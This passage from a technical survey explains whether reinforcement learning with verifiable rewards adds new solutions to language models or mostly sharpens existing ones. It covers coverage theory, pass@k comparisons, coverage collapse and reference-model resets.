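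Shared weights cannot help if no answer to any prompt earns a reward, because then there is no update. This happened with Qwen3-8B in the film-quotation experiment, where no related task produced a reward that might have carried over.

### Whether later rounds add anything

Under ideal reweighting, they don't. Shu and colleagues show that $K$ rounds, each starting from the result of the one before, give

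$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{K r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model. This is what a single round with $\beta/K$ would produce. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ give exactly the table of A and B above. When DeepSeek reset R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps, the ideal equivalent would have been to keep the original reference and shrink $\beta$ at each reset. Zeros remain zeros, and equally rewarded answers keep their ratio.

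Shu and colleagues also prove that spreading a fixed number of samples over several rounds gives a better chance of finding a rare correct answer than drawing them all from the base model. The proof assumes that each round carries out the ideal update exactly, which makes the correct answer more likely even if no sample contained it. A trainer working from real samples can't do that, so the proof doesn't answer the third step. Suppose a prompt's only correct answer has a probability of 0.01%, and training on anything else doesn't change that probability. Ten rounds of 1,000 samples then have a 63% chance of at least one success, the same as 10,000 samples drawn at once, because rounds without a success leave the probability unchanged. Repeated rounds help only after the first success, when each one makes the answer more likely to be drawn again.

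So the third step holds for a list, at least until the first success, but with shared weights it can fail long before then. Suppose a solution needs three unusual moves, each with a 1% chance, so the model writes the whole solution once in a million tries. Suppose also that easier problems reward each move separately, and training on them raises each move's chance to 50%, one move at a time.

| Moves already learned elsewhere | Chance of the full solution |
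|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two | 1 in 400 |
| Three | 1 in 8 |

The probability rises from one in a million to one in eight without anyone having to sample the one-in-a-million event. Each round still rewards only what the model samples, but the second round samples from a model that the first round has changed. Real moves may not carry over this cleanly from easy problems to hard ones, and those that do may not combine. Whether they combine is a question for experiments on composition. In the example, the third step of the argument fails as long as there is some transfer.

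### What is left of the conclusion

The conclusion that the trained model stays within the base model's support is true of strict support, but it rules out no allowed answer, because strict support already contains them all. The conclusion is false of effective support, since even ideal reweighting raised the probability of answer B from 0.01% to almost 1%.

People who make the argument usually mean something in between, that the base model would also have found the trained model's solutions in a practical number of attempts. That could well be true of many training runs. But it doesn't follow from the mathematics of reweighting, because it depends on which problems the trainer chose and on how much rewarding some answers changes the model's other answers through shared weights.

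Ideal reweighting cannot raise an answer's probability from zero or change the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers. These limits are exact. In practice, if the model never earns a reward on a problem, any progress on it has to come from rewards on other problems. How often the model succeeds, on that problem or on related ones, therefore affects how much training it needs.

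### Searching over weights instead of outputs

Besides sampling outputs, a trainer could look for a reward by changing the weights at random and checking whether the altered model does better. In principle this could find behaviour that sampling misses. Suppose one altered model in a thousand solves a problem half the time. A trainer who draws one answer from each of many altered models will then find a solution about once in 2,000 tries, however rare that solution is in the original model's output.

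*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested whether such alterations exist near a trained model. Its method creates many altered models, typically thousands, each by adding random noise to all the original weights. It scores each one on a small training set, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote among their answers. It uses no gradients and no sequence of updates. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat GRPO and similar methods given the same training compute. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved performance on a given task rose with model size. The changes tended to make a model better at one task and worse at others, as one would expect when tasks share weights.

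Gan and Isola describe the training phase as best-of-N in weight space: it keeps the best of N randomly altered models, whereas the usual method keeps the best of N answers. Training still needs a reward, because if every altered model scores zero, the trainer has no basis for choosing among them.

To see what had improved, they sorted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's results on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The vote among altered models got 86.7% right. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had found the right number but not put it in the required format. On another 12.3%, or about 160 questions, the original model's answer was wrong and the vote was right. The original was right and the vote wrong on only 0.7%. GRPO's gains were also a mixture of corrected formats and corrected answers.

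Those 160 questions are the study's best evidence of new behaviour, but the evidence is weak because the study compares one model's answer with a vote of 50. GSM8K is easy enough that the original model might have solved many of the same questions within a few dozen samples, which the experiment would need to rule out. Voting also helps other methods. On Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target, one random-search run with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct reached 70%, while GRPO and two other training methods reached about 79% once they had a 50-way vote as well.

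A toy experiment suggests where the useful changes come from. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, then randomly altered each network's weights 1,000 times and had it continue a straight line. In untrained networks, the alterations barely changed the output. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, the altered networks produced many different continuations that resembled shapes from the training data, and a few fitted the line well. When the training data contained only lines, the unaltered network was already nearly perfect. Random changes to the weights seem mostly to bring out different things a network has already learned.

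The language models behaved similarly. The method failed on GPT-2, gave small gains on a model with half a billion parameters, and scored near zero on a network with no pretraining. Its gains levelled off with more guesses and with larger models. Gan and Isola leave open how far the method can go beyond the base model's abilities. They suggest that going further may mean searching well away from the original weights, where good changes could again be too rare for random guessing to find.

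## Coverage: what learning costs when correct samples are rare

Reinforcement learning can only build on a correct answer once the model has sampled one, so learning from rare answers takes many samples. Several groups of theorists have worked out how the number of samples needed grows as correct answers become rarer. The central quantity in their work is coverage, which measures how readily a model produces correct answers.

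### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ samples on average to get one correct answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define coverage as the average of this number over problems:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of answers to problem $x$ that earn the highest possible reward. Lower coverage values are better. A coverage of 1 means the model is always right, and a single problem with $p = 0$ makes the average infinite.

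Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers to a problem and keeps the one with the highest reward. On a single problem, the chance that at least one of the $N$ is correct cannot exceed $Np$, so even odds of success take at least $1/(2p)$ samples. In the other direction, the chance that all $N$ fail is $(1-p)^N$, which is never more than $1/(Np)$. Averaging over problems gives

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le \frac{\mathcal{C}_\pi}{N}$$

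so $N = \mathcal{C}_\pi/\varepsilon$ samples per problem are enough to keep the failure rate at or below $\varepsilon$.

One very hard problem can dominate the average. Suppose a model solves 99 problems half the time and the 100th once in 10,000 tries. Its coverage is 102, and the last problem contributes 100 of that. If a failure rate of 2% is acceptable, seven samples per problem are enough, because best-of-N can fail on the hard problem and still meet the target. Reducing the failure rate to 0.5% takes about 6,900 samples per problem.

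### A lower bound for every sampling method

Best-of-N doesn't learn anything from its failures, so a cleverer algorithm might find rare answers more cheaply. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that in the worst case it can't. They use a different definition of coverage, the largest factor by which ideal training raises the probability of any answer:

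$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal reweighting of the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the previous section. If a problem has one correct answer and training makes the model nearly certain to give it, this factor is close to $1/p$, so the two definitions roughly agree.

Let $T$ be the number of samples an algorithm draws, $R$ the largest reward and $\beta$ the strength of the drift penalty. In simplified form, the bound is

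$$T \gtrsim \min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R/\beta}\right\}$$

where $\gtrsim$ hides constant factors. In plain words, if ideal training would make some answer a thousand times as likely, an algorithm may have to draw on the order of a thousand samples to get there. The exponential term is there because the drift penalty prevents any answer from gaining more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. The full theorem has smaller exponents and allows one exception, an algorithm that grades at least an eighth of all possible answers.

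In the proof, a single prompt has many possible answers, and only one earns a high reward. An algorithm can find that answer by sampling from the base model about $C_{\text{cov}}$ times. It can also change the model's parameters to try to make that answer common, but only settings close to the right direction help, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

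The bound assumes that the algorithm learns about answers only by sampling them, either from the base model or from versions of it with different parameters. It also assumes that each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, that training adjusts only the weights on those features, and that some setting of the weights gives the ideal policy. The bound doesn't apply when a person provides a worked solution, because the trainer then has the hidden answer without sampling.

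Foster and colleagues also count the answers drawn separately from the answers graded. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, starts by drawing many pairs of answers from the base model and grading only those whose features differ enough from the pairs it has already graded. The number of grades it needs depends on the number of features and hardly at all on coverage, which would help where grading is slow, as with some formal proofs. The number of answers it draws still grows with coverage, as the lower bound requires.

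### Why pretraining gives useful coverage

If rare answers are this expensive, reinforcement learning needs a base model that already gives useful answers a reasonable probability. Pretraining only teaches the model to predict text, so it isn't obvious why it should produce one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer an explanation. They measure the share of responses that a model makes much too rare:

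$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the source of the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. If $\text{Cov}_{1000}$ is 2%, then 2% of the source's responses are at least a thousand times rarer in the model than in the source.

Next-token training keeps this share small because it scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to each training response. If a model makes a response a thousand times rarer than the true source does, it scores $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 points, lower than the source on that response. A model that did this to many responses would score worse than the source overall. Chen and colleagues assume that training selects the highest-scoring model from a set that includes the source. The selected model therefore scores at least as well as the source on the training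 data, so it can't have made many responses far too rare. The guarantee gets tighter with more training examples.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text averages the same log-ratio, and it can be a poor guide to coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the average error at the end of training grew in proportion to answer length, but the share of badly covered responses did not grow. In one run, the average error kept falling while coverage got worse.

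The result also assumes that the training data cover the task. Suppose 10% of the source's responses to a kind of problem are correct, and the model gives at most 1% of all the source's responses less than a hundredth of the probability the source gives them. That 1% could all be correct, which would leave a tenth of the correct responses badly covered. Best-of-N with about a thousand samples would then fail roughly 10% of the time.

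A model with good coverage can still miss rare tricks. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a certain trick, and the model trains on 500 responses. There is a 61% chance that none of them uses the trick, in which case a model that copies the observed frequencies will give it probability zero. This model still scores very well on the measure above, because it misses only 0.1% of the source's responses. The coverage principle explains why pretrained models can usually do what is common in their data, but it gives much less reason to expect them to produce an unusual proof idea that appeared a handful of times.

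### Grading whole answers or single tokens

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies what coverage means for policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. The model writes answers of $N$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options, and every prompt has exactly one correct answer. As in Foster and colleagues' work, the features are fixed and training adjusts only the weights on them. The paper also assumes that, for some setting of the weights, the correct next token scores at least a margin $\gamma$ above every alternative whenever the tokens so far are correct.

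On prompts where the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least $\alpha$, policy gradient does about as well as any method could. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it reaches a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ after grading about

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

answers. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries is therefore a workable starting point.

For accuracy over all prompts, the number of graded answers needed depends on the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. This is roughly the lowest probability of a correct answer after excluding the fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts on which the base model is least likely to be right. In the example of 100 problems, $Q(2\%)$ is one half and $Q(0.5\%)$ is one in 10,000. Reaching an overall error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of graded answers proportional to $1/Q(\varepsilon)$,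 or to $k^N$ if that is smaller. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

The term $k^N$ is the number of attempts needed when guessing blindly, and it grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With 10 choices per token and 20 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ possible answers. Trying that many at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

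If a process reward checks every token, the expected number of guesses no longer grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The algorithm guesses the first token until the checker accepts it, then moves on to the second, and so on. With 10 choices per token, each position takes 10 guesses on average, so a 20-token answer takes about 200.

| | Checking whole answers | Checking each token |
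|---|---|---|
| What one rejection rules out | 1 of $10^{20}$ answers | 1 of 10 choices for the next token |
| Average checks, guessing blindly | $10^{20}$ | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Average checks if the model gives each correct token 50% | $2^{20}$, about 1 million | 20 × 2 = 40 |

These figures are for finding one answer. With process rewards, the number of checks needed to learn a rule that works on new prompts grows as $(Nk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Process rewards also require less of the base model, which only has to give the correct next token a reasonable probability once the earlier tokens are right.

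However, the checker in this theorem has unusually good information. It accepts a token only if everything so far matches the single correct answer, so about 200 queries are enough to recover the whole solution. In effect, it supplies an external trajectory one token at a time. A real grader of partial work usually has much less information, and a real proof can be written in many ways.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrated the difference with a small synthetic task in which answers had 128 tokens and each token had 32 options. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and on four of these the pretrained model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion. Over 4,000 training steps, outcome rewards left the success rate on those four at zero, while process rewards raised it. Outcome rewards were almost certain to fail there because the run graded about four million answers in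 total, far too few to expect a correct one. Prompts in different clusters also had almost nothing in common, so success on one could do little to help with another.

A similar pattern appears in real models. On MATH-500, a post-trained version of Qwen3-8B had a higher likelihood quantile than its base model for most error targets, but on the hardest problems both scored zero. Each probability estimate used only 64 samples, though, so the post-trained model could have become many times better at some of those problems and still scored zero.

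More pretraining doesn't reliably overcome the barrier either. In the worst case, until a model has trained on about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ solved examples, no pretraining method can guarantee a likelihood quantile better than blind guessing. With somewhat more examples, ordinary pretraining brings the error down to about $\varepsilon$, leaving little for reinforcement learning to improve. Many real problems fall between these extremes, with success rates such as one in a hundred or one in a thousand, so policy gradient has some correct samples to learn from.

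### How training can destroy coverage

During training, the samples come from the current model, whose coverage may be worse than the base model's. Huang and colleagues proved that coverage can become exponentially worse even while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse. Their proof is for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method and the basis of GRPO. It uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the collapse.

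They illustrate the collapse with a single prompt that has 102 possible answers. The best earns a reward of 1, another earns 0.8, and the remaining 100 earn nothing. As in the previous section, each update changes an answer's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The first update, worked out from their starting values, looks like this:

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
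|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 6.25% | +0.042 | 6.16% |
| Second-best | 0.8 | 33.3% | +0.157 | 36.9% |
| Each of the 100 others | 0 | 0.60% | −0.002 | 0.57% |

The second-best answer earns a lower reward than the best, but it is more than five times as common, so its score rises almost four times as much. The best answer's score also rises, but not enough to stop its probability from falling, because probabilities must add up to one. The average reward still rises from 0.33 to 0.36 because the second-best answer is replacing worthless ones.

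Further updates continue the trend until the second-best answer dominates and the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer's reward is still 0.2 above average, but the update multiplies that 0.2 by the answer's probability. If that probability had fallen to one in a million, each update would raise the answer's score by only 0.0000002. The average reward therefore stays near 0.8 for many updates before the best answer recovers. In the illustrated run, it first reached 0.99 after 7,364 updates, whereas best-of-N would have found the best answer in 16 samples on average.

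The theorem itself uses a more extreme case, in which the base model gives the best answer one time in six. For the average reward to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum and stay there, training has to pass through a model whose coverage is worse than

$$\frac{1}{7}\, e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this means the model at some point gives the best answer less than once in ten billion tries. But the second-best answer earns 0.9997 for this $\varepsilon$, so stopping training on the plateau would lose almost nothing.

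This example depends on partial credit. With a right-or-wrong reward and a single prompt, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so one cannot rise while the other falls. Most RLVR uses right-or-wrong rewards but trains on many prompts. The average reward across prompts can then rise while success on a rare prompt falls. The theorem doesn't show how often that happens.

### Why resetting the reference helps

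Huang and colleagues give an example in which penalizing drift from a fixed base model doesn't solve the problem of collapse, even though the base model has good coverage. A strong penalty keeps the model too close to the base for the reward to get near its maximum. A penalty weak enough to allow near-maximum reward strongly resists further drift only after the best answer has become extremely rare.

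Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and update the reference model repeatedly. In each round, they make the current model the new reference, then train against it for a while. The penalty allows only a small improvement per round, so no answer's probability can change very much before the next update. Over many rounds, the small improvements add up.

The reweighting formula gives the ideal result of each round. With the penalty used in the illustration, each round multiplies the probability of the best answer by 1.17 relative to the second-best. The best answer starts at about a fifth of the second-best's probability, equals it after 11 rounds, and is common enough after about 30 to bring the average reward to 0.99. Reaching that average in the actual run took 2,911 updates with 100 updates per round, compared with 520 when each round had 10.

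Huang and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee. If every round comes close enough to its ideal result, then after $T$ rounds the average reward is within

$$\frac{\beta \log(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})}{T}$$

of the maximum, where $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's coverage and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. On most prompts, the model also gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did, throughout training. "Most" is fairly loose here, because for 100 rounds the theorem guarantees it on 79% of prompts.

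The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of coverage, but this doesn't avoid the earlier lower bounds, because the rarer good answers are, the more precisely each round has to hit its target, and the more samples it needs. For the versions of policy gradient analysed in full, the total number of samples guaranteed to be enough is proportional to $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$, as it was for best-of-N. Resets help the model keep the coverage it started with, but they don't reduce the number of samples needed to find a rare first success.

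DeepSeek and ProRL's developers both reset their reference models, and the theory may help explain why that works. But R1-Zero's penalty was far weaker than the theory recommends, and Huang and colleagues note that many trainers take only one to four gradient steps on each batch of samples. Resets also didn't stop the later version of ProRL from losing more questions than it gained, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to large models.

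### What the theorems leave open

The lower bounds describe the hardest problems of a given kind. Foster and colleagues use a single prompt with a hidden answer, and the collapse theorem also uses a single prompt, so neither includes easier problems from which the model could learn something useful. Huang and colleagues cite results from simplified models of reasoning in which hints, or training in stages, reduce the resources needed from exponential to polynomial. A trainer with thousands of related problems may therefore need far fewer resources than in the worst case.

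Another large simplification in the full guarantees on how much training policy gradient needs is that training adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of features. Training a real network also changes the features. This could let two problems share a skill they didn't share before, which would make rare answers easier to learn, or it could make training on one problem worsen performance on another. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning large models behaves roughly as if the features were fixed, but they treat this linear case as a starting point for studying real networks.

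Nobody has yet identified the minimum that a base model needs for reinforcement learning to succeed. Good coverage of whole answers is enough for the algorithms analysed here, but it isn't always necessary. With a perfect token checker, a model needs only a reasonable chance of choosing each correct next token. Foster and colleagues relax the requirement in a similar way without such a checker by exploring token by token, but they need stronger assumptions about the ideal policy. With outcome rewards and a varied set of problems, the requirement might be even weaker. Perhaps the model only needs to sometimes solve a few easier problems that use the same skills. Huang and colleagues leave open when training can do more than amplify what a base model already does, and which properties of the base model determine this.

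## Evidence that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent

Researchers can test whether training adds new solutions by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and checking whether it solves the same problems as the trained model. Several groups have done this with open models, and most found that, with enough attempts, the base model solves as many problems as the trained model or more.

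### Crossing curves

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known version of this comparison. For mathematics, they took models that other groups had trained with RLVR, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each with its base model on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME. They did the same for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already received some fine-tuning.

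With one attempt per problem, the trained models score higher, by nearly 30 points in the most extreme cases. As the number of attempts $k$ grows, pass@k rises faster for the base models, and they usually overtake the trained models within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points (roughly 24 problems) at $k=128$.

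The trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models did not. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a run of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

The base model does not always lead at large sample counts. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using six different reinforcement learning algorithms. On 821 held-out competition problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 samples. These results still support sharpening, because one-attempt accuracy on the competition problems more than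 doubled while the share solved within 256 attempts hardly changed.

A trained model's samples are less varied, which could make it seem able to solve fewer problems than it can. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a weak penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is odd because any effect of the penalty should be to preserve variety.

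### Lucky answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models appear to catch up because of lucky guesses. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if both the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, and the final answer are correct.

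Base models probably get more answers right by luck, because their answers vary more and so have more chances to include the correct one. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each AIME 2024 problem. The spread was equivalent to about 8.6 equally common answers for ProRL's base model and about 3.5 for ProRL. With 8,192 samples per AIME problem, they found that the base model scored 93.3% and ProRL 83.3%. Uniform guessing would almost always succeed with that many samples, so the base model's higher score is weak evidence about reasoning.

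Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A smaller model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. The trained model scored higher than the original on this measure at every $K$ up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues got a different result when they checked answers by hand. For the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%, they read every answer that had the right final number.

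| Problems | Base model: solved with valid reasoning at least once | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with pictures | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Before checking AIME, the researchers removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes guess the answer without reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same as those for the full set.

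The two results needn't conflict, because these samples are tiny and come from different models and settings. The judge's standard also matters, since Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as both accurate and complete. A terse but valid solution could therefore fail, and base models may write more of those. With a thousand samples per problem, even a small error rate in the judge can change the result.

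Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $a$, invalid reasoning does so with a lower probability $b$, and a fraction $q$ of the model's samples contain valid reasoning. In a large group of samples, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-q)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{invalid: } \frac{-q(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $a=0.9$, $b=0.1$ and $q=0.2$, valid reasoning gets +1.46 and invalid reasoning −0.36. Training therefore favours valid reasoning even though the verifier only looks at the answer. But the theorem describes valid reasoning that the model already samples becoming more common, which is sharpening.

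The objection seriously weakens mathematics results at very large $k$, particularly where answers are short whole numbers. It weakens the programming results much less, because luck plays little part in them, and Yue and colleagues found crossing curves in programming too.

### How likely the trained model's answers were before training

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model:

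$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Yue and colleagues chose two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 answers to each from both the base model and the trained model. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own more likely answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

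Two problems are very few for such a general conclusion. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found that on the whole of MATH-500, a GRPO-trained model's answers similarly clustered where the base model's average token probability was highest. Even with this larger sample, averaging over tokens can hide a very unlikely step. If a 1,000-token answer depends on one step with a probability of one in a million, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The answer's perplexity would look ordinary, even though the base model would almost never write that answer.

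### Gains and losses, question by question

Wu and colleagues made the same question-by-question counts for other models as they did for ProRL. The counts, and percentages calculated from them, show that the results depend heavily on the starting point.

| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Gained, as share of questions the base model missed | Lost, as share of questions it solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
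| OLMo-2, 1B | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| ProRL, 1.5B, second checkpoint | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL's imbalance is far too large to be sampling noise, but the imbalances for the 1B model and Phi-4 could be. If each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as the 1B model's would occur about one time in seven, and one at least as uneven as Phi-4's about one time in three.

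Another objection is that these benchmarks leave little to gain. Given 8,192 attempts, ProRL's base model solved 99.6% of MATH-500 and all 40 problems from another competition, AMC 2023. Across all the benchmarks, it solved about three questions for every one it missed, so training could lose far more questions than it could gain. The last two columns account for this by showing gains as a share of the questions the base model missed and losses as a share of those it solved. By this measure, ProRL's gains and losses are fairly close, and most of the other models gained a larger share than they lost. The shares make the trained models look somewhat better than they are, because noise produces about as many false gains as false losses and the gains are divided by a smaller number. Even so, the ratio of 3.6 losses to each gain is partly due to the choice of benchmarks.

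Some of the missed questions may also be impossible to get right, regardless of ability. Base models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters all stopped at exactly 71.7% on Minerva, despite thousands of attempts. Faulty reference answers or an overly strict verifier would explain that better than a shared limit on reasoning.

The 1B model had more room to improve, and 10% of the questions it solved after training were new successes, compared with at most 2% for the larger models. But Wu and colleagues gave it only 256 attempts per question, while the larger models got thousands. A base model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so many of the 83 new successes could be questions that the base model could already solve occasionally.

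At ProRL's first checkpoint, a quarter of the losses outside mathematics came from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and forgetting a fact is different from losing a way of reasoning. The totals also leave out Reasoning Gym, the puzzle collection that ProRL trained on and where it improved most.

| Reasoning Gym task | One attempt: base model | One attempt: ProRL | Largest budget: base model | Largest budget: ProRL |
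|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 100% | 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Colouring 20-vertex graphs | 0% | 88% | 90% | 100% (4,096) |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 35% | 49% (16,384) |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 100% | 88% (1,024) |
| Power function | 47% | 62% | 100% | 90% (1,024) |

On the 20-vertex graphs, as on the dice problems described earlier, the base model's successes were mostly very rare rather than absent. On the power-function task, ProRL reached 90% after eight attempts and stayed there through 1,024, while the base model solved every problem within 32 attempts. ProRL seems to repeat the same failures on the problems it misses.

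### Why rare solutions can disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* calls the crossing of the curves pass@k inversion and explains it by dividing the answers to each problem into two kinds, correct and wrong. The base model gives the correct kind with probability $w$, which depends on the problem. Training eventually makes the model give only one kind. Pass@k for that problem then rises by $(1-w)^k$ if the kind is correct and falls by $1-(1-w)^k$ if it is wrong.

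| Base model's success rate | Training settles on | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Correct answer | +50 points | Almost none |
| 1% | Wrong answer | −1 point | −92 points |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of these two kinds of problem, training would raise the score by about 25 points at one attempt and lower it by about 46 points at 256. Whether the trained model looked better or worse would depend only on the number of attempts.

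The damage should therefore occur on what the paper calls boundary problems, which the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, a GRPO group of eight answers has a 92% chance of containing no correct answer. Such a group contributes nothing to the update, but updates on other problems keep changing the shared weights and making the model's outputs less varied. If these changes remove the rare correct answer before training has sampled it often enough, later training does not restore it.

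Rare correct solutions may get little reinforcement before drift makes them less likely. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, the model attempted each of the 2,000 training problems roughly 230 times, with eight answers on each of about 29 passes. At a steady success rate of 1%, it would answer a problem correctly two or three times in the whole run. At 0.2%, it would have a 37% chance of answering correctly even once. Held-out problems get no attempts in training, so their rare solutions are exposed to the drift without any direct reinforcement. Consistent with this, pass@256 in that run fell by 2.9 points on the training problems and 5.2 on the held-out ones.

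The two-mode model assumes the final commitment rather than deriving it from GRPO, so an intervention is better evidence. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* first samples eight answers to each training problem from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none is, the trainer replaces the reward on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Across three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large $k$ over ordinary GRPO. In a study of 3,000 problems, the modified method kept boundary problems that GRPO lost, so part of the loss is avoidable. The method isn't meant to find solutions that the base model lacks.

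### Solutions the model no longer starts

A model could lose a solution because it can no longer carry it out or because it no longer begins it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated the two using Countdown, the puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The puzzle is small enough for a solver to list every valid solution. They grouped solutions by the first number and operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a solution can open with "4 ×" or "9 −". The chance of solving a puzzle through a given opening is then a product:

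$$P(\text{solve via } b) = P(\text{start with } b) \times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid b)$$

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and drew 320 answers to each of 150 held-out puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found fell from 34% to 11%. Even on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, that share fell from 56% to 29%.

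Most of the change was at the start of the answer. For the same set of valid solutions, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 before the first operation and by 0.28 after it. Zhou and Li then chose up to two openings (the first number and operation) per puzzle and measured how often the trained model produced a valid solution that began that way. It did so in 1.8% of attempts on its own and in 21.2% when they supplied the opening. At step 50, supplying the opening had given 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. For 28 openings that had appeared at step 50 but in none of 320 samples at step 275, supplying the opening led to a valid solution 53% of the time.

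The experiment shows that the trained model still had much of the ability it seemed to have lost. It doesn't show that the model could solve these puzzles just as well by varying its openings at random, because the solver had supplied only openings that lead to a solution. When the supplied opening could not work, the success rate was 7% with any method.

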